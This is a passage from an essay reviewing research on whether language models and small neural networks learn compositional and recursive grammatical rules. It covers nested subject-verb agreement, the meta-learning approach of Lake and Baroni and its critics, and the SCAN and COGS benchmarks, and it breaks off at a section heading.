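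The human results came from an earlier experiment, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz and others, 2020). Sixty-one Italian students read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and reported any violation they noticed. Each session began with 40 practice trials. After every trial, including those in the main experiment, the students saw whether they had been right. They found the inner verb harder than the outer one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. They still did better than chance overall.

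The models had received no instructions, examples or feedback. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen pointed out this difference and tried to reduce it. He tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from 2022, and put two or eight grammatical sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", before each test item. These examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test items, and none came from the PSP condition. The two-sentence prompts contained only the short kind of nesting.

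These are the error rates on the inner verb, starting with PSP sentences:

| Test | Errors |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no examples | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla, two examples | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla, eight examples | 15.8% |
| Chinchilla, eight examples, two more plural phrases before the verb | 19.5% |
| Chinchilla, eight examples, one more level of nesting | 38.7% |
| People, first PSP violation after training | 53.7% |

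When given examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors on PSP sentences than the students made over the whole experiment. Even with an extra level of nesting, in openings such as "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters", its error rate was below the students' rate on the easier PSP sentences. A version of the model a tenth of the size also did better than the students. The extra level increased errors much more than the extra phrases did, although the phrases came right before the verb. Lampinen takes this as evidence that the model relied more on hierarchy than on distance.

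His appendix gives figures for the outer verb, which help explain what the examples changed. Without examples, Chinchilla chose the plural for both verbs of a PSP sentence more than 90% of the time, which is right for the outer verb but wrong for the inner one. With eight examples, it got the inner verb right 84% of the time and the outer verb 79%. Its accuracy on the outer verb fell, but it now distinguished the two verbs. A general shift towards singular verbs could not have produced that pattern.

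To check whether the examples had taught the construction, Lampinen used eight sentences with no nested clauses of this kind, such as "The singers know that the violinist plays". Chinchilla still did much better on PSP than the students. He concludes that the examples mainly signal that grammatical sentences with several nouns and verbs are coming. Chinchilla had learned to continue all sorts of web text, including carelessly written text. When Lampinen searched its training data for a loose version of the long nested pattern, he found 181 matches and read 50. All 50 began with a singular noun, and at least seven of the 43 that were actually nested contained clear grammatical errors.

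Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. The 53.7% in the table is the rate at which people missed the violation the first time they saw one in a PSP sentence after training, which is no better than chance. They may have improved with practice, but only 55 people completed the experiment, each saw the PSP violation five times, and the trend fell just short of statistical significance. The miss rate is also an imperfect measure, because people who tend to answer "correct" will miss many violations. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that people simply have the ability that models lack. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

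The comparison is also uneven in other ways. The people read Italian and the model read English. People could report a violation at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose the verb as soon as it came up. Lampinen did not retest GPT-2 or RoBERTa, which may in fact have lacked the ability Chinchilla showed. His finding is narrower but more useful for this debate. He showed that a model can score below chance on nested agreement and, with the same weights, do well once it has seen two easy sentences.

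### Answering questions about nested clauses

Agreement requires only a choice between two verb forms. Hardt asked who did what to whom. In "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", the answer to "Who saw who?" is that the driver saw the student. He numbers sentences by their relative clauses, so this is level 2, or depth 3 by the count used for the dax language. GPT-4, which he tested in late 2024, gave the following proportions of correct answers, scored by exact match:

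| Clause in question | Examples in prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Innermost | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Next one out | 0 | – | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Next one out | 5 | – | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Next one out | 25 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Nine people who answered similar questions in an informal survey scored 0.89, 0.61 and 0.53 at the first three levels. The other models did worse than GPT-4 on nearly all the multiply nested sentences, and Llama 3 8B was almost always wrong even at level 1.

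Hardt recognised that a model could answer questions about the innermost clause without parsing, by taking the two nouns just before the verb. So he also asked about the next clause out, and in another test he varied the length of the noun phrases so that counting back a fixed number of words would fail. With 15 examples, GPT-4 still reached 0.95, 1.00 and 0.64 at levels 2 to 4.

These controls still leave a possible shortcut, because the examples always had the same level of nesting as the test sentence. At level 3, the answer about the second-innermost clause always consists of the third noun, the verb and the second noun, however long the noun phrases are. A model could pick up that template from the prompt. In response to the general worry about examples, Hardt argues that they help a model interpret the task and so reveal knowledge it already has. That may be true, but Lampinen's design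 supports the claim better, because his examples were simpler than his test items. Hardt calls his own results mixed and thinks it premature to credit GPT-4 with pure competence.

In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) set a task that few untrained people could do. In the 2025 version of their study, they gave four models 30 new sentences containing various kinds of recursion. The models had to name the kind, draw a syntactic tree and add another layer of recursion. Three linguistics students graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, drew 87% of the trees correctly, compared with about 36% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

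One item was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". The reasoning model analysed it correctly and added another relative clause, so that "the prose Nietzsche wrote" became "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote". With this change the sentence is still grammatical and means that a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote the prose, but it is easy to misread because "the philosopher Nietzsche" looks like one person.

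Drawing a sentence's tree requires more than processing the sentence, so the older models' poor trees are weak evidence about whether they could process the sentences. For the same reason, o1-preview's success is informative. It could have learned how to draw trees from linguistics textbooks, but it couldn't have memorised the trees for these sentences, because the sentences were new. However, only some of the 30 items involved centre embedding, and the 87% is the score across all 30.

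### How much failure should difficulty produce?

The simplest model of difficulty treats the steps of a task as exact match treats the symbols of an answer: one mistake ruins the whole. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is

```
P(correct) = pⁿ
```

If a model has a 0.98 chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting every step right is 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.45 for 40. A model that uses the right rules but occasionally slips would therefore fail more than half of the 40-step problems. Tests with large grammars, such as RELIC, can easily require 40 steps.

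The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that errors are independent. If a model instead gets every step wrong on 2% of the problems and every step right on the rest, its average accuracy per step is still 0.98, but it solves 98% of the problems at any length. Performance could also fall faster than the formula predicts if deeper nesting makes each step harder, or more slowly if the model checks its work.

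An obvious objection is that if every failure can be attributed to difficulty, no result can disprove the claim that a model has the rule. Lampinen notes that critics of Chomsky have long said the same about human competence. To answer the objection, defenders of the claim must use difficulty to predict how models will perform, and count it against the claim when those predictions are wrong.

The formula predicts a smooth decline in accuracy, at a rate that can be calculated from accuracy on short problems. A model that solves 82% of 10-step problems should solve about 45% of 40-step problems. If it solves none, slips at a constant rate cannot explain the failure. A model that had only learned patterns for depths 1 and 2 should instead do well at those depths and collapse at depth 3. With two possible answers, slips followed by guessing would lower accuracy only to 50%, so they cannot fully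 explain Chinchilla's 91.8% error rate. Lampinen suggests that a fixed bias towards one answer takes over when the model is less sure of the context or the grammar.

If a model has learned the rule but finds the test difficult, its performance should recover when it gets examples that clarify the task or more room for computation, provided these do not supply the rule itself. Performance can recover in this way even when it does not decline smoothly, as difficulty would also predict. With five examples, GPT-4's accuracy on the second-innermost clause fell sharply from 0.98 at level 3 to 0.41 at level 4, but with 25 examples it recovered to 0.84.

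In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked six models questions about sentences with one to six nested relative clauses. Without reasoning, accuracy fell steadily from about 80% to between 24% and 52% as nesting increased. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed to reason before answering, its score on the hardest questions about sentences with six nested clauses rose from 18.0% to 58.8%.

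However, a smooth decline can have other causes. Half of the sentences described unlikely events, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". If models only followed the grammar, with occasional errors, plausibility should make no difference. It made little difference at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap widened with depth. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models increasingly substitute what usually happens for what the sentence means.

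Most of that substitution also disappeared when Claude used more computation. On the easiest questions at level 6, it scored 80.9% on plausible sentences and 43.0% on implausible ones when it answered directly, but 94.6% and 91.9% with reasoning. A model that had no way of pairing the nouns and verbs would be very unlikely to close that gap by reasoning for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek also improved, but they gained more on the plausible sentences, so extra computation did not reduce their reliance on meaning in the same way.

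## The case that structure is learned when training requires it

A network trained on a single fixed language never has to work out a word's meaning from one or two examples. It can store every meaning in its weights, and nothing in the training requires a more general method. According to the third explanation, networks fail on new combinations because ordinary training doesn't require them to learn to apply rules, although they could. Lake and Baroni, whose SCAN commands had exposed the failures of recurrent networks five years earlier, tested this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They kept the network ordinary, using a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, but changed the training so that it practised on 100,000 invented grammars.

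The method is called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Each training episode uses one grammar, with four words that stand for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network's input is a query, which is a new phrase to translate, followed by 14 study examples, each a phrase with its translation into coloured circles. The input never includes the grammar itself. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answers to queries. The next episode gives the same nonce words different meanings, so memorising that "dax" means red does not help. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can get information about a new grammar only from the study examples in its input.

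### An episode worked by hand

Here is a slightly shortened episode that uses function words from Lake and Baroni's own test. (The words have nothing to do with the nouns and verbs of the earlier dax language.)

```
dax → RED     wif → GREEN     lug → BLUE     zup → YELLOW

dax fep → RED RED RED               lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE
wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN   lug blicket wif → BLUE GREEN BLUE
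dax kiki lug → BLUE RED             lug kiki wif → GREEN BLUE

wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN
lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE

Query:  dax blicket zup kiki zup fep → ?
```

The first line gives the colours. The next three lines show that "fep" repeats the colour on its left three times, "blicket" puts the colour on its left both before and after the colour on its right, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right.

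The two longer examples show how the functions combine. The translation of "wif blicket dax kiki lug" begins with BLUE, the colour for "lug", so "kiki" must swap the whole of "wif blicket dax" with "lug". If "blicket" had applied last, the translation would have been GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The other example shows that "fep" also applies before "kiki".

A learner can answer the query by splitting it at "kiki". The left part, "dax blicket zup", gives RED YELLOW RED. The right part, "zup fep", gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. Swapping the two outputs gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. This answer is longer than any in the examples, and the query uses "zup" with function words although the examples show it only on its own. The grammar is also recursive, since the phrases on either side of "kiki" can contain another "kiki".

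### People and the network

Lake and Baroni gave an episode of this kind to 25 people, who had not practised on other grammars and could look at the study examples throughout. The participants translated 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any they had studied. The best of the trained networks got every query right when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer. When they sampled answers from its probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers.

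The closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is partly by design. To imitate people, Lake and Baroni replaced a fifth of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes, such as translating a function word as if it were a colour, and they chose that proportion to match the human error rate. The effect of practice is clearer from a comparison with the same architecture trained in the usual way, on the 14 study examples alone. That network answered no queries correctly in ten runs.

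Practice also helped on established benchmarks. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words in SCAN and COGS between episodes, so that the network had to infer them. On the SCAN test in which "jump" appears only on its own in training, the error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the lexical cases in COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the practised network got everything wrong on SCAN commands with longer outputs and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

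Lake and Baroni expect the method to work when a new episode resembles those used in training, even if its queries go well beyond its study examples, but they do not expect it to help a standard network generalise to unfamiliar kinds of episode.

Some of the resemblance to people appears without training on human errors. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks*, a network trained on many tasks learned to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed. This makes it more plausible that training produces a way of learning and not just memorised answers, though it doesn't show how far that way of learning extends.

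### What a high score can show

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have examined the claim twice. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all of the 200 grammars Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation combine the same kinds of rule as some training grammar, if you ignore which word has which meaning. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) refined the count to 178. Another 21 grammars combined three kinds of rule that had all appeared in training, but never as a set, and only one contained a kind of rule that had not appeared in training.

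Willkomm and colleagues also trained their own transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network, on Lake and Baroni's episodes. The transformer answered 95.2% of the validation queries correctly and the LSTM 87.8%. These scores confirm that the method works as reported, but they mostly measure how well a network handles new meanings for old words in familiar structures, because the validation grammars require little else.

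Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Benchmark evidence, the weakest, is accuracy on new items drawn from the same source as the training items. Behavioural evidence comes from changing one property of the task at a time, such as the length of a phrase or the position of a function word, and checking whether the model still applies the rules shown in its examples. Grammar-level evidence requires researchers to recover an explicit grammar from the model's internal workings and show that it accounts for the model's answers.

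On their view, behavioural tests can show that a model does not apply rules systematically, but only grammar-level evidence could establish that it does. This is a demanding standard, because the evidence that people follow rules is almost entirely behavioural, and nobody has found an explicit grammar in a human brain. If good behaviour is enough to credit people with rules, it should be at least some evidence of rules in a network. The dispute is then mainly about how good the network's behaviour is.

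Lake and Baroni's network sometimes did poorly even on the validation grammars. In one of them, "gazzer" meant "three times" and "fep" meant "twice". Several examples used "gazzer" without "fep", but the only example with "fep" applied it after "gazzer" and produced six circles. Since "gazzer" accounts for three, "fep" must double them. Woydt and colleagues found that the network often applied "fep" as "three times", and that only 41% of its sampled answers in that episode were right.

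Scoring by sampling penalises networks that have learned to imitate human mistakes. It lowers the score of one of Lake and Baroni's released models from 95.7% to 83.8% over all the validation episodes. But sampling doesn't explain the low scores on this episode, because all five models that Willkomm and colleagues tested scored between 37% and 42% on it, including one trained without the imitated mistakes.

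Woydt and colleagues argue that a learner with rules may make systematic errors, such as consistently grouping words wrongly, but not erratic ones. They also object that the network has to answer at once, with no chance to check a guessed rule against the examples. This criticism of the design is fair, but it also gives the network's defenders an excuse for some of its mistakes.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found a more direct problem in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They kept the study examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new queries, and tested the network trained only on correct answers under every assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

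One query they examined closely, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", had the same form as the example worked above. The network got it right under about 46% of the assignments but succeeded on a variant with "zup" in place of "dax". That difference is hard to explain if the network had learned a rule that applies to any colour. Lake suggested privately that they shuffle the study examples, in case the network was reacting to an unlucky order. Shuffling raised accuracy to about 64%, so the order affected the results even though it carries no information about the grammar, but it did not fix the problem.

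### Longer phrases

Willkomm and colleagues' first behavioural tests measured the effect of length. No phrase or answer in training had more than eight symbols. Within that range, the transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4% for two-word phrases to 64.5% for eight-word phrases, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples. Accuracy also fell with length when the researchers held the grammar and the examples fixed, so the decline was not due to harder grammars.

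Occasional errors at a constant rate don't explain it either. If each word carried the same risk of error, 98.4% accuracy at two words would imply about 94% at eight. Even if an eight-word phrase took eight times as many steps as a two-word one, accuracy should still be about 88%.

However, much of the decline on long phrases may come from the difficulty of keeping track of many items, whatever the rules are. Willkomm and colleagues also gave the transformer strings of colour words without function words, so that it only had to list the colours in order. It did this correctly for 64.0% of the eight-word strings that contained several different colours.

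Comparing inputs of the same length gives better evidence about structure. The researchers gave the transformer seven-word inputs containing a function that, like "kiki", swaps the phrases on either side of it. The transformer was right 74–78% of the time when one of the phrases was a single word, but only 36–51% of the time when both had several words. Most phrases in the practice episodes were short, so the network had trained on far fewer cases with two long phrases.

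Performance collapsed beyond eight symbols. Adding a ninth word to the phrase cut the transformer's accuracy to 16.3%, even though the answers still had no more than eight colours, and with ten or more words it was below 1%. The models almost never produced answers that needed more than eight colours. Even when the researchers supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, both models stopped there with a probability of at least 0.98, apparently because they had learned that answers end at that point. This is a failure to generalise, but not a very surprising one, because every training episode stayed within the eight-symbol limit.

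### New meanings and new kinds of rule

Willkomm and colleagues also varied the number of words in the grammar. Increasing the number of colour words from two to six made little difference to accuracy. Adding function words lowered it, partly because there were still only 14 study examples, so each function appeared in fewer of them. Even on queries whose function appeared in at least two examples, accuracy fell from 93% with two functions to 84% with five.

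So the network could handle more new words, provided they were colour words. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that unfamiliar vocabulary is not the main obstacle. However, a new word in these experiments is a familiar token with a new meaning. The networks were trained on nine input words, and the researchers could not add a tenth because it would have had no trained embedding. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their network also cannot output a new symbol, and suggest adding a mechanism that copies one from the study examples.

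Even the choice among familiar symbols affected accuracy. On the difficult query that Goodale and Mascarenhas examined, accuracy was 62% when the colour shown only on its own was green but 16% when it was yellow, although nothing in the grammar makes yellow harder.

The models did much worse on new kinds of rule. In training, every function produced at least two colours. Willkomm and colleagues introduced a function that returns the preceding colour once, so that "dax" followed by the function word means RED. They call this a one-reference rule because its output refers to its argument only once. The rule is about as simple as a rule can be, but in a test of single applications the transformer got none of the new queries right, nearly always giving the colour twice. The LSTM got 35% right.

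Both models also failed when the researchers made the opposite change, giving a colour word a two-colour meaning that the models had to infer from phrases containing it. When tested on the word alone, they always output a single colour, even in episodes where they had reproduced every study example correctly.

The transformer also did poorly when the function word moved. In training, the word always came after its first argument, as in "dax fep". When it came first in the examples, as in "fep dax", the transformer got 45% of new queries right, and only 13% when the function took two arguments.

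Novelty alone did not make the transformer fail. For comparison, Willkomm and colleagues built 19 rules from parts that had appeared separately in its training but never together. The transformer scored 95% on these, against 96% on similar rules it had been trained on. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it fills familiar patterns with new material instead of working out the rule. The 19 rules were a weak test of novelty, though, because their examples looked just like examples of rules from training.

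Goodale and Mascarenhas found a similar limit with repetition. Lake and Baroni's network could learn a function that repeats a colour two to eight times, with accuracy dropping towards eight, but it could not learn one that repeats a colour nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks, leaving out any rules that produced four colours. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training included shorter and longer repetitions. A learner with a general idea of repetition should have been able to do so.

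### Chains of two rules

The most telling failure came on familiar material. Willkomm and colleagues used two functions, f and g, of kinds the network had practised. The function f swaps the phrases on either side of it, while g leaves them in order. The study examples showed each function alone and both ways of combining them, and the models reproduced every example. The researchers then tested the models on a phrase with three function words and, separately, on its parts. In the table, a, b, c and d stand for colour words in the query and for their colours in the answer.

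| Query | Correct answer | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a f b g c | b c a | 100% |
| b c a f d | d b c a | 98.8% |
| a f b g c f d | d b c a | 0% |

The first query is the inner part of the last one, and the second is the last query with that part replaced by its result. A system that applied the rules consistently would get the whole phrase right whenever it got both parts right. If the transformer's errors were independent slips, it would get the whole phrase right nearly 99% of the time, but it never did. It usually answered d c b a, which would be correct if g also swapped its phrases. The version trained without human-like mistakes also failed.

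The examples were enough to determine the answers to the queries, even though the grouping of the words depended on a hidden order of the rules. The researchers checked this by listing every grammar of the permitted kind that fitted the examples, and all of them gave the same answers.

The transformer answered a phrase with three f's perfectly, and Willkomm and colleagues take this to rule out length and the number of steps as explanations. But three such swaps just reverse the whole list, so a network could answer correctly without working through the steps. The other three-step phrases, which mixed f and g, are better evidence. Accuracy on them ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%, so the transformer could handle at least some mixed phrases of the same length.

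The experiment gave the transformer a form of the pencil and paper that Fodor and Pylyshyn allow. When the researchers split the phrase in the right place, wrote down the inner result and put it back into the query, the transformer almost always finished correctly, so it evidently has much of what the task needs. But the researchers chose where to split, which is a large part of understanding a nested phrase. A fairer form of help would let the network write intermediate results of its own choosing.

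### Does a rule have to reach beyond practice?

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply to these critics. The closest is a more general defence of the approach, written before either Darmstadt paper. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that networks have often looked incapable because their training neither rewarded the desired ability nor let them practise it. They think ordinary text gives language models some of that practice. A passage that introduces a new concept and then uses it in a new combination rewards a model for learning the concept quickly.

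Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt that this is enough, because GPT-4 scored only 58% on the task in Lake and Baroni's tests. That score comes from one language model in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what later models can do with the same kind of practice.

Irie and Lake concede that a network that has practised some problems will probably not generalise to very different ones, and that wider abilities may require larger models with more varied practice. This concession, like Lake and Baroni's original one, covers the collapse beyond eight symbols and much of the trouble with unfamiliar rules, but not the results on the two-rule chains, where the rules, the lengths and the kind of episode were all familiar.

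A learner may have rules even if it cannot generalise beyond everything it has practised. The practice episodes fit more than one assumption, as did the even numbers used to train Marcus's network. They are consistent with functions returning any number of colours, but also with functions returning only between two and eight. A learner that adopts the narrower assumption has not made a mistake about its data.

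That defence fails when the study examples contradict the assumption. When the examples plainly showed a function returning a single colour, the transformer failed on new queries and reproduced only 38% of the examples themselves. Its training overrode the examples it was given. A person who had seen only longer outputs might be surprised by such a rule, but could presumably copy an answer that was still on the screen.

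Human performance is hard to use as a standard for how much practice a network should be allowed. Lake and Baroni's participants had never practised this task, but they had spent years using language, and most had probably learned some arithmetic and other rule-based skills at school. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not share the network's failures, and on fourfold repetition they are very likely right. But nobody has tested people on these new tasks, and Willkomm and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether the network makes mistakes where people do.

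It is more reasonable to require a learner to apply a rule wherever its examples determine the answer, as long as the answer is no longer than those it has learned to produce. The practised network meets this requirement fairly well for new meanings in short, familiar structures, but not at all on the two-rule chains. Lake and Baroni were right that practice can produce abilities that ordinary training does not, but their claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn was premature.

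Willkomm and colleagues' transformer and the three that Lake and Baroni released all failed on the same chain and had trouble with the same validation episode, so their failures do not look like the arbitrary gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected. Training seems to have led the models to the same partial structure. That supports the idea that training determines what structure a network learns, even though this training did not produce the full rules.

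Willkomm and colleagues point to a related study with visual puzzles, in which removing two-step combinations from training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%. They see this as a sign that networks depend on the particular combinations they have practised, but Lake and Baroni could equally say that the right training made the harder combinations possible. The obvious next experiment to distinguish these readings is to train a network on many chains of two and three rules, then test it on chains of four that are no longer than its training phrases. If it fails, it is probably learning structures one at a time. If it succeeds, and also handles new arrangements of the rules, it has learned something much closer to a general rule.

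## Models trained from scratch: new words in known positions and deeper nesting

Lake and Baroni designed their practice method to repair failures seen mostly in small networks trained from scratch. These failures were hard to interpret, even though such a network starts with random weights and learns a single invented language. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers traced much of the trouble with new words to factors that have little to do with composition, such as how many verbs the language has or when training stops, but they had less success with new structures.

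### The verb "jump"

The best known of these languages is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes out the actions:

```
jump opposite left and walk thrice
→ LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

In SCAN, "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. The dataset has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands. Its grammar has no recursion, so it can test new words and longer answers but not deeper nesting.

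Lake and Baroni first trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. The networks did much worse when the test differed systematically from the training set. In the length split, they trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2%, so many of the errors, though not all, came from stopping at the wrong point.

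The "jump" split tests a new word in a known position. The training data includes "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of commands, but "jump" only on its own, with the translation JUMP. That one example appears in about a tenth of all training steps. On test commands such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%.

When Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%. They suggested that the output made the difference, because a network that never sees "turn left" in a longer command still writes LTURN in many answers, such as the one for "walk left", whereas it writes JUMP only in answer to the bare word. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this by changing the translation of "jump" to WALK throughout. The input word was as new as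 before, but a transformer now got nearly everything right. That fits the suggestion, although the change also makes "jump" a synonym of "walk", which is a strong hint about how to use it.

Networks with high scores could still make strange errors. One that did well on the "turn left" split could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A learner with a rule for "and" seems unlikely to make that mistake. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN in a 2019 experiment by Dessì and Baroni, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were also unsystematic.

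Lake and Baroni found a similar problem in a small English–French translator. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its translation "je suis daxiste" to the training data, then tried "daxy" in eight other constructions, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated one of the eight correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

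### More verbs

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had already conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. SCAN does contain this evidence, because its only one-word commands are the four verbs, but a learner has just three other verbs from which to notice this pattern.

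Patel and colleagues added more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same rules as "walk". They kept the training set no larger than the original and still showed "jump" only on its own. As the number of verbs grew, the scores of both transformers and LSTMs rose to nearly perfect. With 100 other verbs, the networks could even learn "jump" from the single example "jump twice".

The extra verbs helped only if the training data showed them in use. When most appeared in just one longer command each, the networks still did poorly with "jump". Larger networks also tended to do worse, which suggests that they were memorising the commands. As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which makes a network more likely to treat the words alike.

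In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then trained it further on the original SCAN data, with its three verbs and isolated "jump". If they let all the weights change in the second stage, the transformer did very poorly on "jump". If they froze everything except the embeddings and the output layer, it was nearly perfect. The frozen part evidently contained something that worked for a verb it had never processed, and ordinary training on the narrower data did not preserve it. This is good evidence that networks can acquire structure but don't when their training doesn't require it.

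This result also weakens the case against neural networks in general that was based on the "jump" test, because Patel and colleagues did not change the architecture or give the networks any new information about "jump". But people seem to need far fewer examples of other verbs, so the networks' bias towards general rules may still be weaker than ours. Patel and colleagues accept that architectures designed for such tasks have a stronger bias of this kind.

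### From commands to sentences

SCAN covers very little of English, and Kim and Linzen built COGS in 2020 partly for that reason. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical form, which records who did what to whom:

```
A hedgehog ate the cake
→ *cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁)
  AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)
```

The numbers are again word positions, so x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ is the eating, and x₄ is the cake. The hedgehog is the agent of the eating and the cake is its theme, the thing eaten. The asterisk marks a noun preceded by "the", and these nouns come first.

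COGS has 21 kinds of test, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical. For example, if the training set contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, the network must parse "The baby liked the hedgehog". If a verb appears only in the active, the network must parse it in the passive. The other three are structural. In one, the training set contains phrases such as "on the plate" attached only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the network must parse "The cake on the table burned". The other two test deeper nesting, one with clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and one with phrases, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table". Training sentences go up to depth 2, and test sentences range from depth 3 to 12.

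Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. On the generalisation tests, a transformer scored 35%, an ordinary LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16%. A transformer about five times larger did no better on average. Nearly all the successes were lexical, and the networks scored zero or close to it on the three structural cases.

Kim and Linzen then gave the networks 100 exposure examples for each critical word instead of one. The transformer's overall score rose to 63%, and the two LSTMs' scores rose to 54% and 50%. The transformer's score on moving a common noun such as "hedgehog" from subject to object rose from 31% to 86%. The structural scores did not change, as expected, because the extra examples added no information about nesting.

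In 90.3% of the depth errors, the network ended its answer too early. Its few successes were all at depth 3, with answers no longer than some it had seen in training. This suggests a problem with length, but Kim and Linzen doubted that length explained all of the errors. The LSTMs scored 68% on long answers to familiar kinds of sentence, but 2% or less on deeper chains of phrases. The transformer scored only 13% on the long familiar ones, so its results are much weaker evidence of a separate problem with depth.

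### When training stops

Some of the lexical failures came from stopping training too early. Kim and Linzen stopped once the network no longer improved on sentences of the familiar kinds. This standard practice saves time, but the networks quickly became almost perfect on those sentences while they were still improving on the generalisation tests. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in the original code, and the transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%. With a few other changes, mainly to the scale of the embeddings and the learning rate, they reached 81%.

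The original set-up was also sensitive to the random seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 cut its score to 2.5%, so someone who ran the experiment only with seed 2 might have drawn an even more pessimistic conclusion about transformers.

Csordás and colleagues had to compare networks by their results on the generalisation tests themselves, because scores on familiar sentences no longer differed enough to tell the networks apart. They acknowledge that this risks tuning a network to the test and recommend that future benchmarks include a separate set of generalisation examples for development.

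An overall score of 81% can give the impression that little was left to fix. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list the scores on lexical and structural cases separately, and the improvement turns out to be entirely lexical:

| Transformer on COGS | Lexical cases | Structural cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen, 1 exposure example | 41% | 0% | 35% |
| Kim and Linzen, 100 exposure examples | 73% | 0% | 63% |
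| Csordás and colleagues, 1 exposure example | 95% | 0% | 81% |

Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a network can score almost 86% on COGS without getting a single new structure right.

Csordás and colleagues also returned to SCAN's length split. Standard transformers at the time encoded each word's absolute position, such as first or twentieth. Relative encoding represents the distance between two words, which is just as informative in a long string as in a short one. When trained on answers of up to 26 actions, a transformer with relative encoding and weights shared across its layers got every longer answer right. When trained with the original cutoff of 22, it scored only 20%.

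The gap arises because the length cutoff also removes some combinations of words from training. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, and so does the same command with "walk", "run" or "look", so with a cutoff of 22 the network never sees any of these four verbs with "around left thrice". According to Csordás and colleagues, commands with such missing combinations make up 80% of the original test. A network that handled length perfectly but none of those combinations would score 20%, which is what theirs scored. The repair therefore seems to have fixed the problem with length and exposed a problem with composition that the length split had hidden.

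### The format of the answer

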